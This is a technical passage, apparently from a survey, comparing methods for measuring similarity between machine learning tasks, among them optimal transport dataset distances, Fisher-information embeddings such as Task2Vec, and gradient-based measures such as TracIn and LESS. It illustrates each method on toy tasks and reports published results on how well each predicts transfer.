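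If the two tasks share their label names and the names matter, one can forbid matches between inputs with different labels. The inputs labelled "no" in Task 1 then have to move to those labelled "no" in Task 2, four units away. The distance from Task 1 is now 4 to Task 2 and 1 to Task 3, which is the correct order for zero-shot use. However, this restriction rules out comparisons between tasks with unrelated labels, and such comparisons were a main reason for developing OTDD.

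### How well OTDD predicts transfer

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi tested OTDD on five datasets of small images: MNIST and USPS (handwritten digits), EMNIST (letters), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes). They trained a small network on a source dataset, froze its convolutional layers and retrained its top three layers on a target dataset. They measured transfer as the percentage by which pretraining on the source reduced the error on the target, averaged over ten random seeds. If OTDD predicts transfer, this reduction should be negatively correlated with distance.

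| Source and target | Rank correlation with transfer (Spearman's rho) |
|---|---|
| 16 ordered pairs of the five image collections | −0.59 |
| 11 versions of MNIST (cropped, rotated and so on) to USPS | −0.85 |
| Versions of Tiny-ImageNet, a photograph collection, to CIFAR-10 | −0.74 |
| 42 ordered pairs of seven text datasets | −0.59 |

OTDD placed MNIST closer to the letters of EMNIST than to the digits of USPS, and EMNIST was the best source for MNIST, which a person might not have predicted. The distance seems to require both the inputs and the labels, because the correlation on the image collections weakened when Alvarez-Melis and Fusi left out either one.

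The two strongest correlations come from the narrowest tests, which vary a single source and keep the target fixed. In the Tiny-ImageNet test, accuracy was between about 78.5% and 80.3% for all versions of the source, so the choice of version made little difference. The researchers also discarded cases where accuracy varied too much between runs. The text test is harder and more informative. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on the source and then on 100 examples per class from the target. Training on the source often gave much worse results than using BERT directly, and OTDD partly predicted this.

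*Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a weaker relationship on the same family of image collections, also with only the upper layers retrained. It measures transfer as the accuracy lost compared with training on the full target dataset. The rank correlation between OTDD and this loss was only about 0.4 (positive because larger distances should go with larger losses). The different outcome measure may explain the difference from 0.59, but an engineer who wants to predict how much accuracy will be lost with a given source should expect a correlation closer to 0.4.

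### OTCE and the uncertainty of labels

The optimal transport plan also contains information about labels that the transport distance does not show. *OTCE* (Tan, Li and Huang, 2021) uses the plan to compute a score, called optimal transport based conditional entropy, in three steps.

1. Run the source and target inputs through the source model's feature extractor and find the cheapest plan between the two sets of features. Its cost, W_D, measures how much the inputs differ.
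2. Add up the plan's entries for each pair of a source label and a target label. This gives the joint probability of the two labels, and from it the conditional entropy W_T = H(Y_t | Y_s), which is how uncertain the target label remains when one knows the source label.
3. Combine the two, after standardizing them, as OTCE = λ_1 W_D + λ_2 W_T + b. A least-squares fit on some pairs of tasks with known transfer provides the weights.

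The label term is 0 for both Task 2 and Task 3, because "yes" and "no" each correspond to exactly one new label. It is larger for the task from the previous section that has the inputs of Task 1 but labels only 0 as "no". An old "yes" always means a new "yes", but an old "no" may mean either, so the entropy is half of log 2, or 0.35. LEEP's score for the same task was −0.35, since both measure how uncertain the new label is when the old one is known.

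Tan and colleagues ran 2,600 transfer tests on two image collections, DomainNet and Office31, retraining only the head. The average Pearson correlation between OTCE and accuracy was 0.93, compared with 0.88 for LEEP and 0.73 for the H-score. Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Computing OTCE took about 1/75 as long as retraining.

Most of that 0.93 reflects the number of classes in each target rather than transfer. The DomainNet targets had between 10 and 100 classes, and tasks with more classes are harder whatever the source. When Tan and colleagues gave every DomainNet target 50 classes, the average fell to 0.58 for OTCE, 0.43 for LEEP and −0.35 for the H-score. OTCE still did best, and in a separate test it picked the best of four source models for 86% of targets, compared with 52% for LEEP. But fitting OTCE's weights required measuring the real transfer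 for a tenth of the target tasks, which gave it an advantage over LEEP.

### Faster versions

A library of M datasets has M(M − 1)/2 pairs, and OTDD needs a separate transport problem for each. *Wasserstein task embedding for measuring task similarities* (Liu, Bai et al., 2025) reduces this to M problems by turning each dataset into a list of numbers. The method first gives each label a short vector, so that distances between the vectors approximate the Wasserstein distances between labels. For MNIST and USPS, ten numbers per label were enough to keep the error below 7.3%. The method then attaches each example's label vector to its input and finds the optimal transport plan from one fixed set of reference points to each dataset. The dataset's list records where the plan sends each reference point on average. The ordinary distance between two lists approximates the OTDD, so 100 datasets require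 100 transport problems instead of 4,950.

On the MNIST family, the correlation between this distance and OTDD was 0.91. Liu and colleagues also compared four measures on whole domains of DomainNet, again retraining only the head. Averaged over five source domains, the correlation with poor transfer was 0.62 for OTDD, 0.61 for their embedding, 0.59 for OTCE and 0.58 for a variant of OTCE without fitted weights. The domains share one set of object categories, so the number of classes could not inflate these figures. OTCE's result is close to the 0.58 that Tan and colleagues found with 50 classes per task. However, each source domain has only four possible targets.

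The embedding distance was also larger where a network forgot more of its old tasks while learning a new one.

Slicing removes the slow step because optimal transport between points on a line only requires sorting them. One can use a random projection to turn every example into a single number, sort the numbers for both datasets, measure the distance, and average over many random projections. The difficulty is turning a label into a number. Nguyen and colleagues project all inputs with that label onto a random line, raise the projected values to some power λ, divide by λ!, and average them. They combine five of these averages, called moments, with the example's own projected input, using random weights.

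The toy tasks need only the simplest moment, the class average. With weights of 0.6 for the input and 0.8 for the class average, the input 0 in Task 1 becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the four examples become 0.4, 1.0, 6.0 and 6.6. Task 2 gives the same four numbers, so its distance from Task 1 is 0. Task 3 gives 1.8, 2.4, 7.4 and 8.0, each 1.4 higher than in Task 1. Other weights would give other distances for Task 3. The sliced OTDD is the average distance over many choices of weights.

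The time needed to compute sliced OTDD grows almost in proportion to the number of examples and doesn't depend on the number of classes. On the researchers' machine, the other methods ran out of memory above about 30,000 examples. On the text datasets, sliced OTDD took about a tenth of OTDD's time. Both had a Pearson correlation of 0.48 with the accuracy loss, and sliced OTDD had a slightly lower rank correlation. On altered versions of Tiny-ImageNet, sliced OTDD had a rank correlation of −0.74 with accuracy, compared with −0.70 for OTDD. It also took less time there, while using ten times as many examples.

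Newer methods try to match OTDD more closely. *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025) introduces a distance that followed OTDD better than sliced OTDD did over 100 dataset splits, and *Vertical Sliced Wasserstein Distances for Meta-Measures* (2026) tests another distance on 30 pairs from each of three image collections. Both use a simplified OTDD that compares only whole classes. These experiments show how well the new distances reproduce OTDD, but even a perfect copy would predict transfer only as well as OTDD itself, whose correlation with transfer is about 0.4 to 0.6 when sources and targets both vary.

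### A guarantee for zero-shot use

A correlation gives no guarantee for any particular pair of tasks. The classic guarantee comes from domain adaptation, the study of models whose inputs change while the set of labels stays the same. Ben-David and colleagues proved it in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010). For any classifier h from a given family,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D(S, T) + λ.

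Here ε_S and ε_T are the shares of wrong answers on the source and the target. D is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often the two disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the family can reach.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ. If h is wrong on a target input, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus their disagreement rate on the target. That rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most D. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

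For the toy tasks, let the family be all thresholds, with "yes" on either side. Tasks 1 and 3 have λ = 0, because a threshold of 3 is right on both. D is 25%, because the share of inputs on which any two thresholds disagree differs by at most one in four between the tasks. A perfect Task 1 classifier therefore makes at most 25% errors on Task 3, and the threshold of 1.5 makes exactly that many. Tasks 1 and 2 have D = 0, but any answer that is right on one is wrong on the other, so λ = 100%. The bound therefore allows 100% error, and a perfect Task 1 classifier does get every Task 2 input wrong.

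One can estimate D from unlabelled inputs, for example by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. One can't estimate λ this way, because it depends on the target's labels. Tasks 1 and 2, for instance, look identical from their inputs alone. OTDD uses the target's labels, but it can't replace λ either, because it is 0 for Tasks 1 and 2.

| From Task 1 to | Task 2 (labels swapped) | Task 3 (inputs shifted) |
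|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance between inputs | 0 | 1 |
| OTDD | 0 | 1.41 |
| Transport within the same label name | 4 | 1 |
| OTCE's label term | 0 | 0 |
| Bound on zero-shot error | 100% | 25% |

Mehra, Zhang and Hamm, in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness* (2024), prove a bound for the case where the labels change and one retrains the head. They start from a reference task, such as ImageNet, on which a pretrained model's performance is known. They then change the reference task to resemble the target, by giving its classes new weights, mapping its labels to the target's (wolf to dog, lion to cat) and transforming its features. The loss of the best new head on the target is at most the sum of three terms:

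- the reweighted loss on the reference task,
- the conditional entropy of the label mapping,
- τ times the Wasserstein distance that remains between the changed reference task and the target.

The last term requires that moving a feature by some distance changes the loss by at most τ times that distance. Mehra and colleagues enforce this with a penalty during training, which also limits the available heads. With Task 1 as the reference, Task 2 needs only a mapping that swaps the labels, so the last two terms are 0 and the best new head does at least as well on Task 2 as the old one did on Task 1. The two bounds give opposite results for this pair because one covers zero-shot use and the other covers a retrained head.

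### Limits of comparing only the data

All of these distances depend on how we measure the distance between inputs. If we wrote the toy inputs in millimetres instead of centimetres, every distance would become ten times larger, but no classifier would do better or worse. In images, a difference in brightness may change every pixel and dominate the distance, even if a network easily ignores it. Comparing features from a trained network is often more sensible, and for text it is practically unavoidable, because sentences have no natural coordinates. The distance then depends on which network we choose.

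OTDD is symmetric, so it predicts the same transfer in both directions between two tasks. Tan and colleagues consider this a basic mismatch, since transfer is not symmetric. OTCE's label term can differ between directions. Suppose a source gives each of the four toy inputs its own label. These labels determine the answers to Task 1, so the conditional entropy is 0. In the other direction, each answer leaves two labels possible, and the conditional entropy is log 2, or 0.69. The coupled transfer distance, which belongs with the Fisher measures, instead moves the data while a network trains on it.

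Small samples make datasets look further apart than they are. For example, the samples {0, 4} and {1, 5} both come from the inputs of Task 1, but the distance between them is 1, as large as the distance between the inputs of Tasks 1 and 3. More data reduces this error, though slowly when inputs have many dimensions, and takes longer to process. In the worst case, the time to compute exact OTDD grows with n⁵. Nguyen and colleagues therefore used 5,000 to 10,000 examples per dataset for OTDD in most of their transfer tests. *FlashSinkhorn* (2026) offers a faster method for graphics processors and notes that the official OTDD software stops using these processors above 20,000 points.

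Alvarez-Melis and Fusi left out the loss function and the kind of model so that the distance would not depend on them. As a result, the distance does not reflect how the predictions will be used, which is a weakness when that use matters. *What is the Right Notion of Distance between Predict-then-Optimize Tasks?* (2024) studies models whose predictions feed into a later decision, such as the choice of a route. In two of its settings, a distance predicted transfer considerably better when it compared the best decisions as well as the inputs and labels. However, the weights on these three parts were chosen to maximize the correlation, so the improvement may be smaller on new tasks.

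As with the two mice in the mazes, the distance doesn't depend on which rule a learner prefers when several fit the data. The OTDD from Task 1 to Task 3 is 1.41 whether the model learns a threshold of 1.5 or 2.5, though only 2.5 transfers perfectly. A few more examples could determine which threshold the model learns, but they would hardly change the distance, because one example among a thousand has only a thousandth of the total weight. The same problem arises with distinguishing environments in reinforcement learning.

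## Comparing tasks by their Fisher information

Fisher information measures how much a network's predictions depend on each of its weights, so researchers can use it to compare tasks by which weights matter for each. Distances between datasets, by contrast, do not reflect which features a network needs to solve a task. For example, sorting photographs of clothes by colour and sorting them by garment type can use the same images, but the network relies on different features for each task.

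### How sensitive predictions are to each weight

Suppose a network with weights w gives the label y a probability p_w(y | x) on the input x. Changing each weight w_i by a small amount δ_i changes these probabilities. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Averaged over the task's inputs, it is approximately

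KL ≈ ½ Σ_ij F_ij δ_i δ_j.

The numbers F_ij form the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entries give the sensitivity to each weight on its own:

F_ii = E[(∂ log p_w(y | x) / ∂w_i)²].

E averages over the task's inputs and over labels sampled from the network's predictions. A weight that doesn't affect the predictions has an entry of 0.

For the toy tasks, we can use a logistic model, which answers "yes" with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wx + b)). If w and b are both zero, p is 0.5 for every input. The derivative of the log probability is (y − p)x for w and y − p for b, where y is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Since (y − p)² is always 0.25, the diagonal entry of the Fisher information is 0.25 times the average of x² for w, and 0.25 for b. The average of x² in Task 1 is (0 + 1 + 16 + 25) / 4 = 10.5, so its diagonal is (2.625, 0.25). Task 2 has the same inputs, so its diagonal is the same.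 Task 3 has (4.125, 0.25), because its inputs are larger and a change in w has more effect on larger inputs.

### The Task2Vec procedure

*Task2Vec* turns each task into a list of such values, called its embedding, and compares the lists.

1. Choose a probe network and fix its feature extractor. Most of the experiments used ResNet-34, an image network pretrained on ImageNet.
2. Retrain the probe's head on the task.
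3. Estimate the diagonal Fisher information of the weights in the feature extractor. The full matrix has an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too many to store, so the method ignores interactions between weights.
4. Average the values within each filter, a group of weights that detects one pattern anywhere in the image. Every task then has one number per filter, regardless of how many classes it has.
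5. Compare the embeddings of different tasks.

Direct estimates in step 3 are unreliable when a task has few examples, so the researchers add random noise to the weights and learn how much each filter can tolerate before the loss rises too far. A filter that tolerates little noise has high Fisher information. The procedure also pulls all the noise levels towards a default, so a task with hardly any data ends up at that default, which the researchers call the trivial embedding.

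The embedding mostly reflects examples that the retrained probe is unsure about. With two classes, an example's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probe's predicted probability for one class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and almost 0 when the probe is confident. Harder tasks therefore tend to have larger values, and the embedding's magnitude correlated with test error in the experiments.

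### Distances and the correction for complexity

The angle between two embeddings would depend mainly on the few filters with the largest values. The symmetric distance therefore divides each entry by the sum of that entry for the two tasks:

d_sym(A, B) = d_cos( F_A / (F_A + F_B), F_B / (F_A + F_B) ).

Here d_cos is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists. The distance between Tasks 1 and 2 is 0. For Tasks 1 and 3, the scaled lists are (0.39, 0.5) and (0.61, 0.5), which gives a distance of 0.025. Without the scaling, it would be 0.0006, because the entry for w is much larger than that for b.

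A small distance does not make a task a good source. A model trained on a simple task may have learned too few features to help, even if the target is very similar. Pretraining on something large and varied, such as ImageNet, often works better. The asymmetric distance therefore gives complex sources an advantage:

d_asym(A → B) = d_sym(A, B) − α d_sym(A, trivial).

The last term measures the source's complexity by its distance from the trivial embedding. In the experiments, α = 0.15 worked best. Suppose a simple source is 0.10 from the target and 0.2 from the trivial embedding, while a complex source is 0.15 from the target and 0.8 from the trivial embedding. Their asymmetric distances are 0.10 − 0.03 = 0.07 and 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03, so the complex source ranks first even though it is less similar to the target.

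### Why a task and its opposite share an embedding

The labels could not have affected the toy values above, because a model with zero weights gives every answer a probability of 0.5. But Task 1 and Task 2 still have the same Fisher diagonal after training. Suppose training on Task 1 gives w = 2 and b = −5, which puts the threshold at 2.5. The same training on Task 2 gives w = −2 and b = 5. Every p becomes 1 − p, which leaves p(1 − p) unchanged, so the diagonal is (0.234, 0.026) for both tasks.

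The same happens in a deeper network. If the head gives feature z_k the weight v_k, the derivative of the log probability with respect to a weight u in the feature extractor is

(y − p) Σ_k v_k ∂z_k/∂u.

Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every v_k and turns p into 1 − p. The expected square of the derivative stays the same, so the embedding does too. *Task2Vec* lists this invariance among the method's useful properties. The optimal transport distance between the two tasks is also 0. Both results suit a retrained head but not zero-shot use. The sign of the gradient would distinguish the tasks, but Fisher information squares the gradient, which removes the sign.

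### Choosing a feature extractor

The main experiments tested whether the distances can be used to pick a good feature extractor for a new task. The researchers collected 1,460 image classification tasks, including telling species apart and recognizing attributes of clothes. They also trained 156 feature extractors, most of them by fine-tuning an ImageNet network on one task or a group of related tasks. To find the best extractor for a task, they trained a new head on each candidate. All this took about 1,300 GPU hours.

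One test used 50 species tasks and an extractor trained on each. For each target task, the extractor trained on that task was excluded. A mixed test used tasks from all the collections, with 26 extractors to choose from. The table gives the average error with the best extractor, then the relative increase in error when the extractor was chosen by methods that need less computation.

| Choice of extractor | Species tasks | Mixed tasks |
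|---|---|---|
| Best available (error) | 31.2% | 22.9% |
| Asymmetric distance | +10% | +29% |
| Symmetric distance | +43% | +40% |
| Always the general ImageNet network | +30% | +76% |
| Random | +60% | +112% |

On the species tasks, the symmetric distance did worse than ignoring the task and always using the ImageNet network, so the correction for complexity accounts for much of the method's success there. The correction helped less on the mixed tasks, where errors with the asymmetric distance were still 29% above the best available. Learning an additional correction for each extractor from its measured results on other tasks reduced the excess error only slightly, to 7% on the species tasks and 28% on the mixed tasks.

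For a given task, most specialized extractors were no better than the ImageNet network, but a few were much better. A method for finding them is most valuable when the target task has few examples, because training on so few examples can't make up for a poor choice of extractor.

Evidence from other researchers is mixed. *Is Pre-training Truly Better Than Meta-Learning?* (2023) combined tasks from collections of photographs and handwritten characters. The distances formed three groups: pairs of photograph tasks, pairs of character tasks, and mixed pairs. This was an easy test because the two kinds of image look nothing alike. *Model Selection with Model Zoo via Graph Learning* (2024) used either Fisher embeddings or simpler ones that ignore the labels as inputs to a system that predicts which model suits a dataset. The Fisher embeddings had no advantage in most cases, although they contained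 13,842 numbers and the simpler ones contained 1,024.

### Fisher embeddings for language tasks

Vu, Wang and colleagues applied the method to language tasks in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* (2020). Their 33 tasks involved classifying text, answering questions or labelling each word, for example as a noun or a verb. They fine-tuned BERT on a source task and then on a target task, for every pair and with different amounts of data.

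Their embedding differs from the original procedure in two ways. They fine-tuned all of BERT on each task instead of only its head, because this predicted transfer better when data were scarce. They also computed the gradients with the true labels instead of labels drawn from the model's predictions, which gives the empirical Fisher information. To compare tasks, they combined separate rankings from different parts of the network.

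For each target, they ranked the 32 possible sources by similarity and recorded the position of the source that actually helped most. A random order would put it at 16.5 on average. With full source datasets and 1,000 target examples, its average position under the Fisher embedding was 8.2 for classification, 4.0 for question answering and 4.4 for word labelling. Averaging BERT's representations of the text, without using the labels, gave 8.6, 4.1 and 8.5. The Fisher embedding therefore made a large difference only for word labelling, where many datasets label the same collection of text in different ways. Neither embedding explained some of the more surprising results, such as the large benefit of training on parts of speech before answering questions that require reasoning about a paragraph.

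Computing Fisher information takes a separate gradient for every example, which is slow in most software. Adam, a widely used optimizer, already stores a running average of each weight's squared gradient during training to set the size of its steps. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) avoid computing the separate gradients by using these stored values in place of the Fisher diagonal.

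The empirical Fisher information squares each example's gradient and then averages, while Adam averages the gradients in a batch before squaring. If a batch has two examples with gradients of 1 and −1, the first calculation gives 1 and the second gives 0. Adam's running average also includes squared gradients from earlier in training, when the weights were different.

To test the substitute, Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT again on 22 of the language datasets. Computing the Fisher information took 51,902 seconds in total, or more than 14 hours, while loading Adam's values took less than 0.1 seconds. As a simple baseline, they also ranked the sources by their number of training examples. The table shows the average position of the best source, so lower is better. The last column shows the average for a random order.

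| Targets and candidate sources | Fisher | Adam's values | Dataset size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, all 21 sources | 9.0 | 6.7 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
| Question answering, all 21 sources | 8.0 | 5.8 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| Classification, 10 sources of the same kind | 4.6 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Question answering, 10 sources of the same kind | 5.3 | 4.5 | 7.4 | 5.5 |

Adam's values did best in every row, but the differences are hard to interpret. The Fisher embedding was only somewhat better than a random order. Ranking by size was worse than random in two of the four rows and slightly better in the other two. For question answering with sources of the same kind, dataset size slightly beat Adam's values (84.4 to 84.0 out of 100) on a score for the whole ranking that gives most weight to the top positions. Li and colleagues note that many sources gave similar results, which makes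 the rankings noisy, and they don't claim that either version is better. Adam's values seem to be an adequate substitute for the Fisher embedding, but the experiment is weaker evidence that either can find the best source.

For larger language models, Sweeney compares the full Fisher matrices of the head instead of only their diagonals. The head's gradient on an example is the product of the features entering the head and the error in the predicted probability of each word, so a matrix that would be unmanageably large can be compressed into a 16-kilobyte summary. On Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 text domains and 24 candidate sources per target, the method picked the best source for 46% of targets, compared with 4% for a random choice. Comparing the features alone also gave 46%, so Fisher information added nothing on ordinary text.

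The Fisher comparison did help in Sweeney's experiments where the tasks differed only in the pair of words used as answers. The features were the same for every task, so comparing them found the best source in 20% of cases, no better than chance. The Fisher comparison found it in 67%. It can detect a change of answer words because it keeps the model's original head, in which every word has its own output. For the same reason, it works only for tasks that share a vocabulary or another common set of outputs.

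### The path from one task to another

A Fisher embedding describes each task separately. The coupled transfer distance, which Gao and Chaudhari (2020) introduced in *An Information-Geometric Distance on the Space of Tasks*, instead measures how far a model's predictions have to move as one task gradually changes into the other.

1. Train a model on the source task.
2. Match source examples with target examples using an optimal transport plan.
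3. Move each source example gradually towards its match, blending both the inputs and the labels, and keep training the model on the blended examples.
4. At each small step, compute the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the update. Add up √(2 KL) along the path and average over the examples.
5. Use the path length for each pair of examples as the new cost of matching them, find a new plan, and repeat until the total length settles.

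Fisher information determines the length of each step, since 2 KL is approximately Σ_ij F_ij δ_i δ_j. In the toy example, we can turn Task 1 into Task 3 by moving every input up by 1. The logistic model's threshold then moves from 2.5 to 3.5, and the path length is about 0.29. To turn Task 1 into Task 2, we can keep the inputs fixed and blend the labels. The model's w then goes from 2 to −2, every prediction crosses 0.5, and the path length is about 2.5. Another matching might give a shorter path, but these two paths show that the method can detect a label swap.

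| From Task 1 to | Task 2 (labels swapped) | Task 3 (inputs shifted) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Fisher distance, zero weights | 0 | 0.025 |
| Symmetric Fisher distance, trained weights | 0 | 0.032 |
| Length of the path described above | 2.5 | 0.29 |

The distance is asymmetric. It was 0.18 from MNIST's handwritten digits to CIFAR-10's photographs, and 0.06 in the other direction. Gao and Chaudhari found the same asymmetry when they measured how far the weights moved during ordinary fine-tuning. Because the distance depends on predictions instead of weights, one can compare it between networks of different designs. A larger network had shorter distances for every pair of tasks, which fits the common observation that larger models transfer more easily.

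Gao and Chaudhari describe the correlation between their distance and the difficulty of fine-tuning as strong. On four tasks from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, their distances had a correlation of 0.43 with the fine-tuning distances (p = 0.13), compared with 0.03 (p = 0.98) for Task2Vec. On five groups of classes from CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.14 (p = 0.05), compared with 0.07 (p = 0.17) for Task2Vec. Their distance did better both times, but four or five tasks are too few for the results to be conclusive. Even comparing the fine-tuning distances with themselves gave p = 0.09 on the four tasks.

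Predicting transfer with this distance also takes a lot of compute. The distance took four or five rounds to converge, and each round requires training the model all the way from the source task to the target. Fine-tuning would probably be a faster way to find out how well one source transfers to one target. The distance is more useful for studying why some transfers are hard.

### The probe, its pretraining and the amount of data

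The choice of probe network affects the results. With a ResNet as the probe, the asymmetric distance led to 10% more error than the best choice on the species tasks. The increase was 11% with a DenseNet and 38% with VGG-13, an older design. Gao and Chaudhari add that a small probe makes tasks look far apart.

Pretraining matters because the embedding can only describe a task through features the probe already has. If a task depends on a texture that no filter detects, no entry in the embedding will reflect it. Ousherovitch and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks*, use Task2Vec embeddings to place a new task near similar known ones, given only a handful of examples. They report that the embeddings are stable enough for this if the probe is adequately pretrained, but caution that the distances between far-apart tasks may not match the true differences.

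The amount of data affects the embedding even if the task stays the same. With fewer examples, the estimate moves towards the trivial embedding, so two small datasets may look similar because both are small. The asymmetric distance also treats a small source as a simple one. This may be reasonable when choosing a source, since a model trained on little data has probably learned less, but it mixes the size of a dataset with the nature of its task. *Task2Vec* attributes some of the mismatches between its distances and the biological taxonomy to small samples.

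More data also makes the choice of probe less important. On the ten species tasks with the most examples, the excess error with VGG-13 was 5%. Choosing an extractor at random also did much less harm on those tasks, with an excess error of 14% instead of 60%. The embeddings are therefore least reliable on small datasets, where choosing a good source matters most.

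## Comparing gradients

Comparing gradients directly keeps the sign that Fisher information removes, so it can distinguish a task from its opposite. Gradients are also closer to what an engineer wants to predict, because training consists of steps along them.

### The effect of one small step

A task's gradient g gives, for each weight in the network, the rate at which the task's loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, so with a learning rate of η, a step on task A changes the weights by −η g_A.

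Any small change δ in the weights changes the loss on another task B by about g_B · δ. The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Substituting the step on A for δ gives

L_B(after) − L_B(before) ≈ −η g_A · g_B.

The step on A also lowers the loss on B if the inner product is positive, and raises it if the inner product is negative. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) uses the same formula to describe forgetting, with B as a task the model learned earlier.

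Most researchers divide the inner product by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(g_A, g_B) = g_A · g_B / (|g_A| |g_B|).

The cosine between two gradients runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. It ignores their lengths, which is sensible when the lengths mostly reflect the scale of each loss, but this also removes information about how much training on the source task changes the target's loss. A source with a cosine of 0.9 and a gradient of length 0.01 lowers the target's loss much less per step than a source with a cosine of 0.3 and a gradient of length 1.

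Both the cosine and the inner product are symmetric, so the formula predicts that, at the same weights and learning rate, a step on A helps B exactly as much as a step on B helps A. Asymmetries like the one between the Job Interview and Calendar environments must therefore come from factors the formula omits.

### The toy tasks

We again use the logistic model with both weights at zero, where p is always 0.5. The gradient for w is the average of (p − y)x, and the gradient for b is the average of p − y. In Task 1, the gradient for w is (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 5) / 4 = −1 and the gradient for b is 0, so the full gradient is (−1, 0). It is (1, 0) for Task 2 and (−1, 0) for Task 3.

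The gradient cosine is −1 between Tasks 1 and 2 and +1 between Tasks 1 and 3, so it correctly ranks Task 3 as closer to Task 1 for zero-shot use. The optimal transport and Fisher distances between Tasks 1 and 2 are both 0. However, the cosine does not reflect the shift between Tasks 1 and 3 at all.

The result for Task 2 depends on both tasks sharing a head. If each task instead has its own trained head on a shared feature extractor, and Task 2's head is the negative of Task 1's, then the error p − y and the head's weights both change sign. These changes cancel, so the gradients in the feature extractor are identical, with a cosine of +1. Gradients should therefore be compared using separate heads if the head will be retrained, and using a shared head for zero-shot use.

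*Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) describes a larger version of the label swap. Both tasks used the same inputs, and the second task's targets varied from identical to the first task's to their opposite. As the targets moved toward the opposite, the two tasks' gradients opposed each other more and the network forgot more of the first task.

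Gradients also contain information that the inputs lack. *GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences in the language model Llama 2 7B and found that the similarity of their embeddings poorly predicted the similarity of their gradients.

### Inter-task affinity

One can also take the step and measure what happens, instead of relying on the approximation. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning*, did this to decide which tasks to train together in one network. They trained all the tasks at once, with shared features and a separate head for each task. At regular intervals, they updated the shared weights using only task i's gradient, measured task j's loss on the same batch, and then undid the update. The affinity of i for j is

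Z(i → j) = 1 − L_j(after) / L_j(before),

averaged over training. It is positive if training on i helps j. For a small step, it is approximately η g_i · g_j / L_j, so the two directions differ mainly because each divides by a different loss.

On five tasks from the Taskonomy images, the groups chosen by affinity had a test loss 10.0% lower than one network trained on all five, and 1.5% lower than five separate networks. Grouping by gradient cosine worked equally well there but took 140 more GPU hours, and it did worse on face photographs. For nine attributes of those faces, choosing partners by affinity gave two attributes their best training partner, one its worst, and the other six a partner at least as good as the average.

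These results are for training on tasks jointly, not one after another. Fifty and colleagues cite earlier work in which task similarities from transfer learning did not carry over to joint training.

### Scoring single training examples

The same formula can score individual examples. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced TracIn, which adds up the estimated effects of a training example z on a test example z′ over all the training steps t that use z:

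TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_t η_t g_t(z) · g_t(z′).

Replaying every step would take too long, so the practical version uses a few saved checkpoints. Garima and colleagues tested it by mislabelling 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images. A mislabelled image tends to have an unusually large influence on its own loss, so they ranked the images by this self-influence. The top 20% contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than 50% for two earlier methods.

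*LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) adapts TracIn to choose training data for language models. Given a few examples of a target task, the method searches a large pool of instructions and answers for the ones most useful to train on.

1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool and save four checkpoints. This stage uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of added ones.
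2. At each checkpoint, compute the weight change that each candidate would cause and the average gradient of the target examples. Compress each into 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves inner products.
3. Score each candidate by the cosine between the two, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints.
4. Train on the 5% of the pool with the highest scores.

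The method compares gradients by their cosine because a long answer's gradient is an average over many words and tends to be small. With the plain inner product, the method selected mostly short answers, and the resulting models did worse.

The pool had about 270,000 examples. The table shows the scores of Llama 2 7B after training on the selected 5%, a random 5% or the whole pool.

| Target task | Random 5% | Selected 5% | Whole pool |
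|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages) | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

The selection was better than random on all three benchmarks, but better than the whole pool only on TyDiQA. For one Bengali question about a passage, methods that compare words or internal representations selected Bengali text from unrelated tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS selected an English question about a passage, which suggests that gradients reflect the task more than the language of the text.

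### The principal-gradient distance

Yao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fast and effective molecular property prediction with transferability map*, compared tasks that predict properties of molecules, such as toxicity. They computed the gradient of an untrained feature extractor repeatedly without updating it, and called the average the principal gradient. Their distance is

d(A, B) = |g_A − g_B| / (|g_A| |g_B|).

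This distance is 2 between toy Tasks 1 and 2 and 0 between Tasks 1 and 3. Unlike the cosine, it depends strongly on the gradients' lengths. Two gradients that point in the same direction but have lengths of 1 and 0.1 are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 apart, which is farther than the opposite gradients of Tasks 1 and 2. The derivation also assumes that the inverse of the gradient can be used in place of the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, which need not be true.

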